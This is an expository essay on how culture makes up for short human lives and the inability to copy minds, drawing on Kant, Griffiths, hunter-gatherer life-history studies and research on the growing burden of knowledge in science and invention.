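# Short lives and shared knowledge: how culture makes up for the limits of the individual human mind

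## The argument and the terms it uses

In 1784 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* that human reason can develop fully only in the species, not in the individual, because no one lives long enough. People take about two decades to become competent, work for a few decades more, and can pass on what they have learned only by showing and telling. Yet people know and can do far more than any one of them could work out in a lifetime. The difference comes from culture, meaning the knowledge, skills, methods, tools and institutions that people acquire from one another rather than from their genes or their own trial and error. The argument has had a new use since machines began to learn, because engineers can copy what a machine has learned, which nobody can do with a person.

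### Kant's Second Thesis

The most important passage in the essay is its Second Thesis. Kant wrote that reason, unlike instinct, needs "trial, practice, and instruction" to get from one level of insight to the next, and he saw no limit to its progress. One man would therefore have to live "excessively long" to learn the full use of his capacities. Since life is short, the work takes a series of generations, perhaps too many to count, each passing its enlightenment to the next. In the Third Thesis, he admitted it was strange that the earlier generations toil on the foundations of a building in which only the last will live.

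Both parts of this idea are older than Kant. Hippocrates taught that life is short and the art long. *The art is long and life is short*, an essay in the *British Journal of General Practice*, points out that the art he meant was medicine. Pascal's *Preface to the Treatise on Vacuum*, a fragment of 1647, pictures mankind through all the centuries as one man who lives forever and keeps learning.

Two years after the Second Thesis, Kant developed the Hippocratic saying in a long footnote to *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*. He imagined a mind made for the sciences that has reached mature judgment. If it kept its youthful vigour for as long as several generations of scholars last, it would advance the sciences much further than those generations do. But it ages just when its skill and experience have brought great discoveries within reach, and it must leave the next small step to newcomers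 who start again from the ABC.

This claim is stronger than the claim that science needs many people. Kant expected a chain of short-lived scholars to get less far than one long-lived scholar working the same total number of years, because everyone in the chain spends so much time catching up. He offered no cases, so this is a conjecture. But unlike the saying about short lives, it makes clear that short lives hold knowledge back only because learning is so hard to hand on. If a newcomer could receive the old scholar's whole mind, a death would set the sciences back very little.

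In the same footnote, Kant supposed that nature makes people adults at 16 or 17, when in a simple state of life they can support themselves and a family. He thought civilised life requires so much more skill, and so many favourable circumstances, that it delays adulthood by about ten years on average. These figures are one philosopher's estimates, but the footnote already contains the idea that culture lengthens the time people spend learning before adulthood.

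Kant rejected the idea that heredity could spare people from learning the ABC. Kleingeld (1999), in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, explains that Kant took people of every era to be born with the same predispositions for reason. He thought that differences in skin colour had developed over many generations and become hereditary, but that experience counted against the same happening with reason. The progress made over history is therefore a growing body of learning, which people pass on through teaching and through social and cultural institutions. Lenczewska (2025), in *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason*, finds the same view in Kant's lectures, where he says that other animals know by instinct what to do, while humans must be taught and so need care for longer.

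Kleingeld qualifies the phrase about the ABC. Latecomers take over their predecessors' results without literally repeating every step, and only then can they add something. Teaching also has its own history and improves over time, so the whole process reinforces itself. Starting again therefore takes real effort, but the amount can change, and Kant does not settle whether better teaching can keep up with the growing amount there is to teach.

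### Doing without nature's purpose

Kant's own argument for his conclusion depends on a premise that few people would now accept. The shortness of life implies only that no individual develops reason fully, not that the species ever will. To reach the conclusion about the species, Kant relied on his First Thesis, which says that every natural capacity of a creature is destined to develop completely in the end, since nature does nothing in vain. This is teleology, the explanation of things by the purpose they serve, and Kleingeld calls Kant's version pre-Darwinian and outdated.

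On Kleingeld's account, Kant gave the idea of a purpose in history only "regulative" status, meaning that it guides inquiry but does not count as knowledge. *Reason as a species characteristic* (2009), a commentary on Kant's 1784 essay, likewise takes him to recommend a point of view from which to write history rather than to state a law that history follows.

The argument can in any case do without the teleology. Without it, there is no guarantee that human capacities will one day develop fully, or even that each generation will surpass the one before. Kant himself remarked in 1786 that progress seems constantly at risk of falling back into the old crudeness. The remaining claims concern how long people take to learn, how long they live afterwards and how they pass on what they know. Researchers can check all of these without asking whether nature has a purpose. Dropping the teleology does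 not, however, answer the objection of Johann Gottfried Herder, Kant's former student, that a species is nothing apart from the individuals in it.

### Griffiths's three limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, came to similar conclusions from cognitive science. He works on psychology and computer science at Princeton and asks what is distinctive about human intelligence when it is compared with machines instead of other animals. He describes the problems that a mind has to solve, asks what an ideal solution would look like, and uses the answer to explain why people think as they do. He argues that the problems people face share three constraints. People have limited time, limited computation (one brain each, of fixed capacity) and limited communication, since no one can transfer the contents of one brain directly to another.

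Limited time limits the data a person can learn from. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing that many. Even in safer conditions, the time available affects how long people should explore. New information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it, so people should explore when young and later rely on what they know, and a longer life would justify a longer period of exploring. A lifetime also holds well under a million hours of experience. Griffiths uses these limits to explain why people can learn quickly from a few examples. Such learning depends on inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that leads a learner to favour one conclusion over another, and he suggests that evolution gave people much of theirs. He contrasts this with GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which was trained on more than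 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to produce that much text.

He argues that limited computation leads people to break problems into parts and reuse partial solutions. His example is the Rubik's cube. Computer searches have shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table and have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Their whole method would fit in a short booklet.

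The mathematics for this is rational metareasoning, the theory of how much thinking a decision deserves. In the classical picture a rational agent chooses the action *a* whose outcome *x* has the highest expected utility *u*. A metareasoner chooses a computation *c*, and chooses the one for which this quantity is largest:

max over *a* of E_c[*u*(*x*) | *a*] − cost(*c*)

Here E_c is the expected value as computation *c* estimates it. More thinking is worthwhile only as long as the improvement in the choice outweighs the time and effort spent. Griffiths uses this to explain why people seem so error-prone to psychologists and so resourceful to computer scientists, because saving effort produces both the shortcuts and the mistakes. It also implies, although he does not put it this way, that it will often be rational to use an answer someone else has already worked out, because doing so takes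 little effort.

Griffiths treats a range of cultural practices as ways of coping with limited communication. When a tiger eats a person, everything that person had not yet told anyone is lost, whereas little would be lost if it ate a machine that had already sent its experience to a copy. Teachers give a learner with little time the best data available. Language is the closest people come to copying what is in one brain to another, and writing outlasts the writer. Division of labour lets each person see far more cases of one kind. These practices produce cumulative culture, which people improve over generations until it holds what no one person could have worked out in a lifetime.

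He also sketches how a chain of short-lived learners could reason better than any of its members. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after *n* observations is proportional to how well *h* predicts the latest observation, multiplied by the probability that *h* had before it:

p(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ∝ p(*d*ₙ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ₋₁)

A particle filter is an algorithm that uses a sample of hypotheses to approximate the correct probabilities. It weights each hypothesis by how well it explains a new observation, then draws a new sample in which heavily weighted hypotheses appear more often. Suppose each hypothesis is one person's belief, and the new sample is the next generation choosing whom to learn from, with a preference for people whose beliefs have done well. The distribution of beliefs in the population will then come close to the correct probabilities, even though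 each person holds only one belief and nobody calculates anything. The model assumes that learners can tell who has done well and that they copy the chosen belief exactly. It shows that learning across generations could work this way, but it doesn't show that human societies do.

The three limits make one another worse, and the limit on communication matters most. If people could freely copy the contents of their minds, many learners could pool what they had seen and many brains could work on one problem, so a short life and a small brain would be much less of a handicap. However, as Griffiths says, all vertebrates share these limits. Cats live shorter lives than people and cannot copy their minds either, yet they have nothing like human culture. The limits therefore explain why culture is useful, but something else must explain why humans have so much of it.

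### The argument in seven steps

Put together, the two versions give an argument of this form:

1. A human being needs many years to become competent.
2. The working life that follows is short.
3. Nobody can copy what one mind has learned into another.
4. So other people did most of the thinking that a person relies on, and culture holds the results.
5. So a person's unaided ability is small beside the same person's equipped ability.
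6. The first three premises do not hold of machines.
7. So anyone who compares human and machine minds must allow for this difference.

Biologists use "life history" to mean the timing of growth, maturity, reproduction and death that is typical of a species. The claims about slow learning and short careers are about the human life history. A working life lasts from reaching competence until losing it or dying. Copying means directly transferring everything one system has learned to another. Engineers do this with an AI model when they duplicate its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. A lecture or an apprenticeship is not copying in this sense, because it passes on only part of what the teacher has learned, and only as fast as the pupil can take it in.

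Unaided ability is what a person could work out without anything learned from others. Equipped ability is what a person can do with the knowledge, methods and tools that culture has supplied. Someone alone with a scrambled cube and no hints has to rely on unaided ability, while someone who has studied the booklet has equipped ability. But the example overstates what unaided ability can do, because even the person without the booklet has language, counting and some practice with puzzles, all of which came from other people. No one has ever observed an adult's unaided ability in isolation, so researchers have to infer it, and how they do so matters a good deal.

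Slow learning, short careers and the lack of copying are not enough to show that most of the thinking people rely on came from others. They would be just as true of a people who knew very little and used only what a clever adult could reinvent. The conclusion also depends on the fact that what people use has outgrown what any one of them could produce. That is a matter of history, and it may be truer of some societies and skills than of others.

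Relying on other people's thinking is different from being unable to do without it. A cook who follows a recipe, for example, might have managed well by tasting instead. Unaided ability is much smaller than equipped ability only where redoing other people's work would take more time or talent than one person has. Finding out how often that is true requires examining each skill separately.

The claim about machines also has exceptions. Griffiths mentions space probes, which face many of the same constraints as people because they have little spare power and a slow connection to Earth. Whether a machine escapes the human limits depends on how people build and use it. The list does not include his limit on computation separately, but that limit still matters, since a mind with much more capacity might become competent sooner or rediscover more by itself.

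The last step is that human and machine intelligence should be compared with care, which does not imply that either is superior. Griffiths concludes that the two differ in kind, but a reader could accept all seven steps and still rank them, provided that the unit of comparison is clear. The unit could be a person, a team or a society on the human side, and a model, many copies of it or a system with tools on the machine side.

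### Three senses of "limit"

People who agree that the individual mind is limited, and that culture has something to do with it, may mean quite different things. A physician can serve as the example, since medicine was the art that Hippocrates called long.

No physician could discover anatomy, infection and anaesthesia in one career. This limit is the individual's, and culture makes up for it. "Limit" has this sense in Kant's Second Thesis and in nearly everything in Griffiths.

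But the physician must also spend many years learning what earlier physicians found out, and still more years before adding anything to it. In this sense, culture burdens learners and causes the limit they run into. Economists use the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount that each generation must learn before it can add anything new. Kant's ten-year delay of adulthood is another example of culture as a burden.

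When a physician reads a dose off a table and has never worked one out, culture replaces the physician's own thinking. Offloading, or leaving thinking to culture, means relying on answers, methods or other people's expertise that culture supplies instead of working the matter out oneself. If this limits anyone, it does so by leaving a capacity unused. Kleingeld reports that Kant welcomed the new Socratic teaching of his day because it encouraged children to think for themselves, whereas the older methods had aimed at blind obedience. He wanted pupils to adopt what earlier generations had learned and still keep their own judgment.

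A change in culture can help in one of these ways and hurt in another. A better textbook lightens the load, but it may also lead students to stop working things out. Similarly, evidence about one of these ways may not apply to another. If scientists now make their first discoveries at a later age than they used to, that is a reason to think the load has grown, but it is not evidence that physicians reason worse when they have a dosing table.

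## Whether the long human childhood is needed for learning

The argument starts from the claim that people need many years to become competent. Childhood is long, but children grow as well as learn during those years, so their small bodies may hold them back as much as their lack of knowledge does. Anthropologists have studied the question mainly among hunter-gatherers, because humans lived that way for most of their history and because researchers can weigh the food that people of different ages bring in.

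### A debt that adults repay

In *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) made the best-known case that learning explains the long childhood. They propose that human ancestors came to specialise in nutrient-rich foods that are hard to get, such as game, nuts and buried roots. Getting these foods takes skill, so the young spend years learning and produce little. As adults, they produce much more than they eat, and the surplus feeds the next generation. Kaplan and colleagues call what a person builds up during childhood "embodied capital". This includes strength and coordination as well as skill and knowledge, so learning is only part of their explanation.

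They compared wild chimpanzees with hunter-gatherers who had little modern technology or medicine:

| | Hunter-gatherers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Survive to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Further years expected at 15 | 39 | 15 |
| Mother's age at first birth | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| Months between births | 41 | 67 |
| Lowest yearly death rate | about 1% | about 3.5% |
| Diet: food simply picked or gathered | 8% | 95% |
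| Diet: food extracted from soil, shells and the like | 32% | 3% |
| Diet: hunted food | 60% | 2% |

The human diet figures are shares of calories, while those for chimpanzees are mostly shares of feeding time.

Chimpanzees feed themselves once they are weaned, at about five, but human children do not. Kaplan and colleagues had figures by age for three peoples, the Ache and Hiwi of South America and the Hadza of Tanzania. In all three, children ate more than they produced until at least their mid to late teens. By 15, children had eaten more than a quarter of the food they were expected to eat over a lifetime but had acquired less than 5% of the food they would ever acquire.

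How far children lag behind adults depends on the food. Ache toddlers gather some kinds of fallen fruit at 30% of the best adult rate. Ache men get the most meat per hour of hunting in their mid-thirties. Boys of 10 get about 1% as much, and men of 20 get a quarter as much. Hiwi women keep getting faster at digging roots until somewhere between 35 and 45.

Natural selection would not favour such a slow start unless it paid off later, since an animal that waits to reproduce may die first. Kaplan and colleagues built a model of this trade-off. In it, selection maximises *W*, the energy that an individual can expect to put into reproduction over a lifetime:

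*W* = e^(−μ*t*) × (1 − λ) × *P* / (μ − *g*)

Here *t* is the length of the juvenile period and μ is the yearly death rate, so e^(−μ*t*) is the chance that a child who has survived infancy will reach adulthood. *P* is the rate at which a new adult produces energy, λ is the share of energy that goes into staying alive, and *g* is the rate at which adults keep improving with experience. A longer juvenile period raises *P* but lowers the chance of living to use it. The best length is the one at which the two effects balance:

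(d*P*/d*t*) / *P* = μ

Another year of development is worthwhile if it raises adult production by a larger percentage than the risk of dying in that year. At the lowest human death rate in the table, a gain of just over 1% is enough, whereas a chimpanzee would need more than 3.5%. (These numbers are only an illustration, because the model assumes that the death rate is constant over life, which it isn't.) Lower death rates therefore favour longer childhoods. In the model, an animal that gains more from its development also has more reason to invest in staying alive. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, also treated the large human brain as an investment, with early losses and later gains.

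The model doesn't specify whether the yearly gain comes from learning or from growth. Kaplan and colleagues took the balancing condition from the biologist Eric Charnov, in whose model the young animal only grows. The equation is the same either way, so only evidence about actual foragers can settle the question.

### When hunters reach their peak

Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, had a much larger sample, with 23,747 observations of 1,821 foragers at 40 sites, most of them male hunters. Nobody can observe skill directly, so they inferred it from what the hunters brought home, allowing for the length of the trip and for companions, dogs and guns. Their formula for skill at age *x* multiplies a part that declines with age by a part that rises:

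*S*(*x*) = e^(−*mx*) × (1 − e^(−*kx*))^*b*

The rate *m* stands for ageing. The rate *k* stands for everything that improves as a person grows up, with knowledge and strength lumped together, and *b* sets how much that part matters. On average, skill peaks at age 33, but the peak is very flat. A typical hunter has 89% of maximum skill at 18 and falls below that level only after 56. The average age of peak skill ranges from 24 to 45 across sites.

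These results seem to conflict with the finding that Ache men at 20 had only a quarter of peak returns, partly because the two figures measure different things. The Ache figure is meat per hour, while the 89% is an inferred ability, and a small difference in ability can make a large difference in meat. Still, Koster and colleagues did not find, on average, the distinct middle-aged peak that earlier studies of the Ache had reported, so the theory may have been based on an unusual people.

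The curve is also weakest in childhood. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy point out in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (2022) that only 7% of those observations come from people under 20, and 0.2% from children under 10, so its early part depends more on the formula than on data. They collected published figures on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. At 5, the average child brought in about 20% of what a 20-year-old did, and at 10 about half. Returns from fruit rose quickly and reached adult levels in adolescence, while returns from tubers and game rose more slowly and probably peak only well into adulthood. This is the order that Kaplan and colleagues predicted.

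But children produce more than the theory first assumed. Pretelli and colleagues mention a six-year-old Hadza child who reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day. When researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips, instead of measuring only what they brought back to camp, they found that the children often acquired more food than an adult needs in a day. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, cites this work and suggests that the theory may need changing, because hunting skill also develops earlier than the theory assumed. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, had interpreted the same hunting data as replicating Kaplan's findings.

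Hagen's reading seems better. A peak in the early thirties fits the original theory, but an 18-year-old with nearly nine-tenths of peak skill is already a competent hunter, and the next 15 years add fairly little. Hagen's simulation of hunter-gatherer families' food budgets still showed a large food deficit in the parents' middle years. To close it, the older children had to produce more food, the mother had to stop having children, and the grandparents had to contribute food.

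According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of ethnographic studies, whether it takes 20 years to learn to hunt and gather depends on the skill. By the end of late childhood, children can make simple tools, gather plants and hunt small animals. They don't learn to hunt big game or make tools with several parts until much later. Among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and farm in Bolivia, hunters' kill rates did not peak until age 39.

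### Learning or growing

All these figures combine the effects of learning and growing. Blurton Jones and Marlowe found a way to separate the two among the Hadza, some of whom had spent time at boarding school, where they kept growing but did little foraging. If people need all those years to learn, the Hadza who missed some of them should be worse foragers. Pretelli and colleagues report that when Blurton Jones and Marlowe paid Hadza to take foraging tests, time at school did not lower collection rates.

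This is a clever test because school takes away practice without stopping growth. But a result about collecting food may not hold for hunting, and Kaplan and colleagues describe a case that points the other way. Most young Ache men who grew up on reservation settlements are much worse at hunting with traditional weapons than older men who grew up in the forest. This comparison is weaker than the Hadza test because it rests on unpublished data and the older men have had more years to practise, but it concerns hunting, the skill that the theory predicts takes longest to learn.

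Bird and Bliege Bird studied two Australian peoples, the Meriam and the Martu, and concluded that body size is the main limit on children's foraging. Among the Meriam, who collect food from the sea, children took no longer to master the more mentally demanding kinds of foraging than the simpler kinds. Martu children hunt goanna lizards on rocky outcrops, where their short legs and slow walking matter less, and walking speed predicted their success well. But neither study measured knowledge. As Pretelli and colleagues note, size, strength and knowledge tend to increase together, so a measure of size will include some of the effect of the other two.

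A later study, *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, did measure knowledge. It found that foraging returns rose with age at different rates for different foods, as Kaplan's theory predicts, but that people who knew more about the local ecology did not get higher returns. This counts against the learning account, though knowing facts about plants and animals is only part of being good at finding them.

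The best evidence that foraging takes learning as well as physical growth comes from adults who are new to it. Anthropologists who live with foragers soon collect fruit as fast as their hosts do, but Kaplan and colleagues knew of none who could hunt, dig roots or crack nuts at the local rate. One such anthropologist, Kim Hill, could chop down palms as fast as Ache women and was a little slower at getting out the edible heart. Despite some practice, he never matched their speed at extracting the starchy fibre. Ache girls lack the strength to cut quickly, and they also cannot yet judge whether a palm will fall to the ground or get stuck in the trees around it.

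### What the brain costs a child

Children may stay small for so long partly because their brains use so much energy. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak, this use equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of the child's daily energy needs. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the share of resting metabolism at 20 to 25% in adults, and gives the older estimates for children as 87% in newborns and 44% at age five. The 2014 estimates put the peak at age four or five instead of at birth, PsyPost reported. They rest on glucose measurements from only 36 people and brain volumes from 402, according to Kazinform.

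Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the age when their brains use the most glucose. As the brain's demand then falls, growth speeds up until puberty. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that hunter-gatherer children between 5 and 10 grow at about half the rate typical of primates of the same weight. Kuzawa attributes this slow growth to the body diverting energy to the brain. He adds in Harvard University's *Inquiry & Impact* that as childhood learning took more energy, it slowed growth and delayed maturity, which left more time to learn.

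*Glucose war between brain and brawn* (Medical Xpress, 2014) describes a reply in which Skoyles disputed the mechanism. He attributed the link to the risk that muscles will cause low blood sugar, rather than to a trade-off in how the body divides its energy. Slow growth would protect the developing brain under either explanation.

This complicates the dispute about size. If children are small partly because their brains use so much energy, then a child who is too weak to dig up a tuber is weak partly because of having a brain that can learn. But glucose use doesn't measure learning, and its peak at age four or five can't by itself explain why people remain dependent into their teens.

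### Exploring before exploiting

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, gives a reason for a long childhood other than the time it takes to learn particular skills. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, she compares growing up to simulated annealing, a computer science method for searching through possible solutions to a problem. The search starts "hot", jumping between very different solutions, and then cools, making smaller and smaller changes to the best solution found so far. Gopnik thinks four-year-olds search in the hot way, while adults mostly fill in the details.

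Gopnik has a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over, which gets hardly any food into his mouth but is a good way to learn about spoons and avocados. Gopnik says that children are better than scientists at problems with unusual answers. Experienced adults are right to want strong evidence before giving up a belief that has worked well, but this makes them more likely to miss unusual cases.

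Some invented numbers illustrate Griffiths's point that a longer life justifies more exploring. Suppose that trying a new foraging method means losing a day's food, and that one trial in a hundred turns up a method that adds 1% to the food of every later day. With *n* days left to live, the expected gain from a trial is *n*/10,000 days' food, so the trial is worthwhile only for someone with more than 10,000 days left, or about 27 years. By Kaplan and colleagues' figures, a 15-year-old hunter-gatherer can expect 39 more years and should try the method, while a chimpanzee of the same age can expect 15 and should not. A child whom adults feed also loses almost nothing when a trial fails, so the surplus that Kaplan described makes it easier to explore at the age when the results will be useful for longest.

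Gopnik's proposal does not depend on foraging being especially hard, so the finding that Hadza schoolchildren can collect food as well as anyone does not count against it. But her examples are of very young children, so they give a good reason for having a childhood but much less reason for it to last until the late teens.

### Knowledge, brains and childhood

The cultural brain hypothesis gives culture a much larger part than Kaplan's theory, in which it hardly matters where the skills come from. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues assume that a bigger brain is a greater burden on an animal but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the animal to survive or reproduce. In their computer simulation, individuals first learn from a parent or by themselves. They may then use a longer juvenile period to learn more, either alone or from the most successful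 members of their group. Their chance of surviving to have offspring depends on their brain size and knowledge. Brain size, reliance on other people's knowledge and the length of the juvenile period all evolve together.

Under some conditions this process reinforces itself. If learners learn enough of what their elders know, knowledge builds up over the generations. There is then more worth learning, which favours bigger brains and longer childhoods, and these allow the next generation to learn and add still more. Muthukrishna and colleagues find that the conditions are narrow. Learning from others has to be accurate compared with what individuals can find out alone, and learners need a choice of people to learn from, some of whom know more than others. Someone must also have discovered something worth copying. A species that has come to depend on this process can't easily abandon it, because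 a loss of accuracy would favour smaller brains again.

They suggest that once brains were about as large as birth allows, knowledge kept growing by other means, such as division of labour, formal schooling and later parenthood. This is close to Kant's idea that civilised life delays adulthood.

Richerson and Boyd also argue that humans could not sustain large brains and long childhoods without culture, because children who receive good tools and methods produce much more than they could by their own efforts.

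*A model for brain life history evolution* is a useful check because it leaves out cumulative culture. Its individuals face nature alone, with help only from their mothers, yet they still evolve the main human life stages and brains and bodies the size of ancient humans'. Large brains are an advantage in this model when food is hard to get and success depends steeply on skill. A long childhood could therefore have evolved for skills that each learner works out alone. Richerson and Boyd think it did not, because real foragers get so much of what they use, from their tools to their rules for cooperating, from other people, which is evidence that neither simulation can supply.

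### Grandmothers

Kristen Hawkes, an anthropologist, thinks long life came first and slow development followed from it. Her grandmother hypothesis begins with food that children can't get for themselves. The Hadza's year-round staple is a tuber that grows deep underground, and Hawkes and Blurton Jones observe that young children are not strong enough to dig it up effectively. Women past childbearing dig about as fast as younger women and spend more time at it. If these older women fed their grandchildren, their daughters could wean each baby earlier and have the next one sooner. Women who stayed vigorous longer would then leave more descendants, and human lives would lengthen.

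Hawkes, in *Cognitive consequences of our grandmothering life history*, then appeals to a pattern across mammals, in which longer-lived species develop more slowly and have larger brains. The balancing condition in Charnov's model would explain the slower development, because a lower death rate makes it worthwhile to grow for longer, even if the only gain is a bigger body. On this view, children learn a great deal because they take a long time to grow up, and they would take about as long even if they had little to learn.

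Kaplan and colleagues object that the hypothesis doesn't explain why men live about as long as women, or why hunters take so long to reach their best. They also doubt that grandmothers produced enough food. Among the Ache and the Hiwi, women past childbearing acquire less than half as much food energy as adult men do. Richerson and Boyd agree that these figures are a problem, but think grandmothers may have mattered more at an earlier time, when brains were smaller and children needed less food. Hagen's simulation can't settle the matter, because its results are the same no matter who gives food to whom. Both sides accept that older people feed younger ones and that long lives go with slow development. They disagree about which change started the others, and records of what living foragers bring home probably can't resolve that.

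### How much the argument needs

The argument about culture requires only that competence takes many years, whatever made childhood long. If Hawkes is right, slow development is a side effect of long life, but people must still spend years learning to hunt big game. The stronger claim, that childhood evolved for learning, would help explain why humans have so much more culture than other animals, which also have short lives and can't copy their minds.

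The evidence about size and strength matters more because it bears on whether children need the time to learn or just to grow. If a 12-year-old girl digs slowly only because she lacks muscle, neither better teaching nor copying an expert's mind into hers would make her competent sooner. This may be roughly true of collecting fruit and other simple foraging. Lack of strength is a much less plausible explanation for hunting, since anthropologists are full-grown and still hunt badly, and it can hardly explain why scientists now train well into adulthood. For the hardest foraging skills, the premise holds in a modest form. People take nearly two decades to become competent, though an unknown part of that time is simply growing, and then perhaps 15 more years to gain the last tenth of their skill.

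## The short working life and the growing cost of learning what is known

A young hunter has to learn about as much as his grandfather did, but a young physicist has to learn more than physicists did two generations ago because of the discoveries made since. The growth of knowledge may therefore delay the start of a scientist's working life. The claim that working lives are short is also easiest to check in science and invention, because papers, patents and prizes are dated.

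### Longer training, narrower expertise, bigger teams

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, explains why inventors would be expected to start later. People cannot hand over knowledge as they would a machine, so each discovery that inventors need to know about adds to the training of those who come later. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that a person must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows.

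Newcomers can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a smaller part of their field, which means they need other people who know the rest. Jones's example of needing others is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor worked on it with him, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

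To find out whether inventors in general behave like this, Jones used 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents do not record ages, so he matched names and postcodes against a public-records website, which gave him birth dates for about 56,000 inventors. He also had data on Nobel laureates in the sciences and economics.

| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors' age at first patent | 1985–1999 | up 0.66 years per decade |
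| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different field | 1975–1993 | down about 6% per decade |
| Inventors per patent | 1975–1999 | up from 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Laureates' age at highest degree | 1858–1990 | up 4.1 years per century |
| Laureates' age at their great achievement | 1873–1998 | up 5.8 years per century |

The trends among inventors hold across most technological fields. Jones divided the patents into 36 categories. Teams grew in all of them, switching between fields became rarer in 34, and the age at first patent rose in 29.

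The data on inventors' ages are the weakest. Jones counted only people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, because an older newcomer might have held patents from before 1975. This excludes anyone who first patented after 35, which probably makes the trend look smaller than it was. He also had birth dates for only 7.5% of American inventors, and nearly all of those inventors had patented something independently at some point. The results changed little when he adjusted for the differences he could observe.

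The laureates are a small and unusual group, but their records go back much further. They were 38.6 years old on average when they made their great achievement. These achievements came later in life over the century, and most of that delay matches the later age at which the laureates finished their degrees. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) plots the results of a related analysis by Jones of 294 scientists and inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make a great advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. After 40, their chances declined in the same way in both years, so they did not make up later for the productive years lost at the start of their careers.

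In science, the premise that working life is short is best read to mean that a career is short compared with the amount there is to learn, which keeps growing. A scientist who finishes training at 27 and retires at 65 still has 38 years, as long as the typical hunter in the last section stayed within about a tenth of peak skill. The hunter's 38 years ran from 18 to 56, so the scientist starts almost a decade later, much as Kant supposed.

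### Why deeper fields don't start later

One of Jones's findings seems to go against his own explanation. If learning more takes longer, then inventors in difficult fields should start later than inventors in easy ones. They hardly do. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. Inventors of amusement devices got their first patent at 29.5 on average, and so did inventors working on nuclear technology and X-rays. (For this comparison Jones looked at people between 23 and 33, which leaves the averages limited room to differ, but he got the same result with other age ranges.)

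His answer is that people choose their fields. If toys took less study than drugs and paid as well, more people would invent toys until the competition brought earnings down. In his model this continues until every field rewards the same amount of study equally. People then study for about as long whatever they choose, and in a deep field they simply learn a smaller share of it. If each person learns an amount *K*, and a field contains an amount *D*, the smallest team that covers the field is:

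team size = *D* / *K*, rounded up to a whole person

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone learns 10 units of knowledge. An inventor needs one partner to cover a field of 15 units, while a field of 40 units takes a team of four. If the larger field later doubles to 80 units and people study longer, so that each learns 12, covering it takes a team of seven. Each person then knows more than before but a smaller share of the field.

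Longer training and narrower expertise are hard to explain together unless the field has grown. If people had studied for longer while the field stayed the same size, their expertise would have become broader. Jones also compared patents from the same years, using the number of earlier patents in each one's chain of citations to estimate how much knowledge it built on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and solo inventors who had worked on them were less likely to change fields. Average team size differed widely between some fields, with 2.91 inventors on a drug patent and 1.41 on a patent for an amusement device.

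### Mesoudi's ceiling

Jones's inventors keep making progress, but they need more and more people to do it. Mesoudi asked whether the time and effort of learning could stop progress altogether. He began with a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had used to explain how a small population might lose technology. Other researchers dispute that explanation.

In Henrich's model, each of *N* newcomers tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them do worse, but a few do better, through luck or a fruitful mistake. The average skill in the population, *z*, then changes in each generation by:

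Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Here α is the systematic loss in copying, β is the spread of copying errors, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. The logarithm comes from the assumed pattern of errors, which puts the best of *N* people ahead of the average by β ln *N*. In a larger population, the best person to copy is therefore more skilled. If the population is large enough for this gain to exceed the loss, skill grows by the same amount in every generation, with no upper limit.

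Henrich's loss is the same whether people are copying a stone tool or a space shuttle. Mesoudi thought it more reasonable that people lose more when there is more to copy, so he multiplied the loss by the skill that the previous generation had accumulated:

Δ*z* = −α*z* + β(ε + ln *N*)

Growth now stops at the point where the loss equals the gain:

*z*\* = β(ε + ln *N*) / α

With β = 1, α = 0.1 and a population of 1,000, skill gains about 7.5 in every generation before copying losses. Copying loses 2 when skill is at 20 and 5 when it is at 50. At about 75 the loss equals the gain, so skill stops rising. A population of 10,000 has a ceiling of about 98, so ten times as many people raise it by less than a third. Doubling the original ceiling would take about 1.8 million people, or the same 1,000 people with α halved. If the model is even roughly right, better ways of passing on knowledge raise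 the ceiling far more than adding people does.

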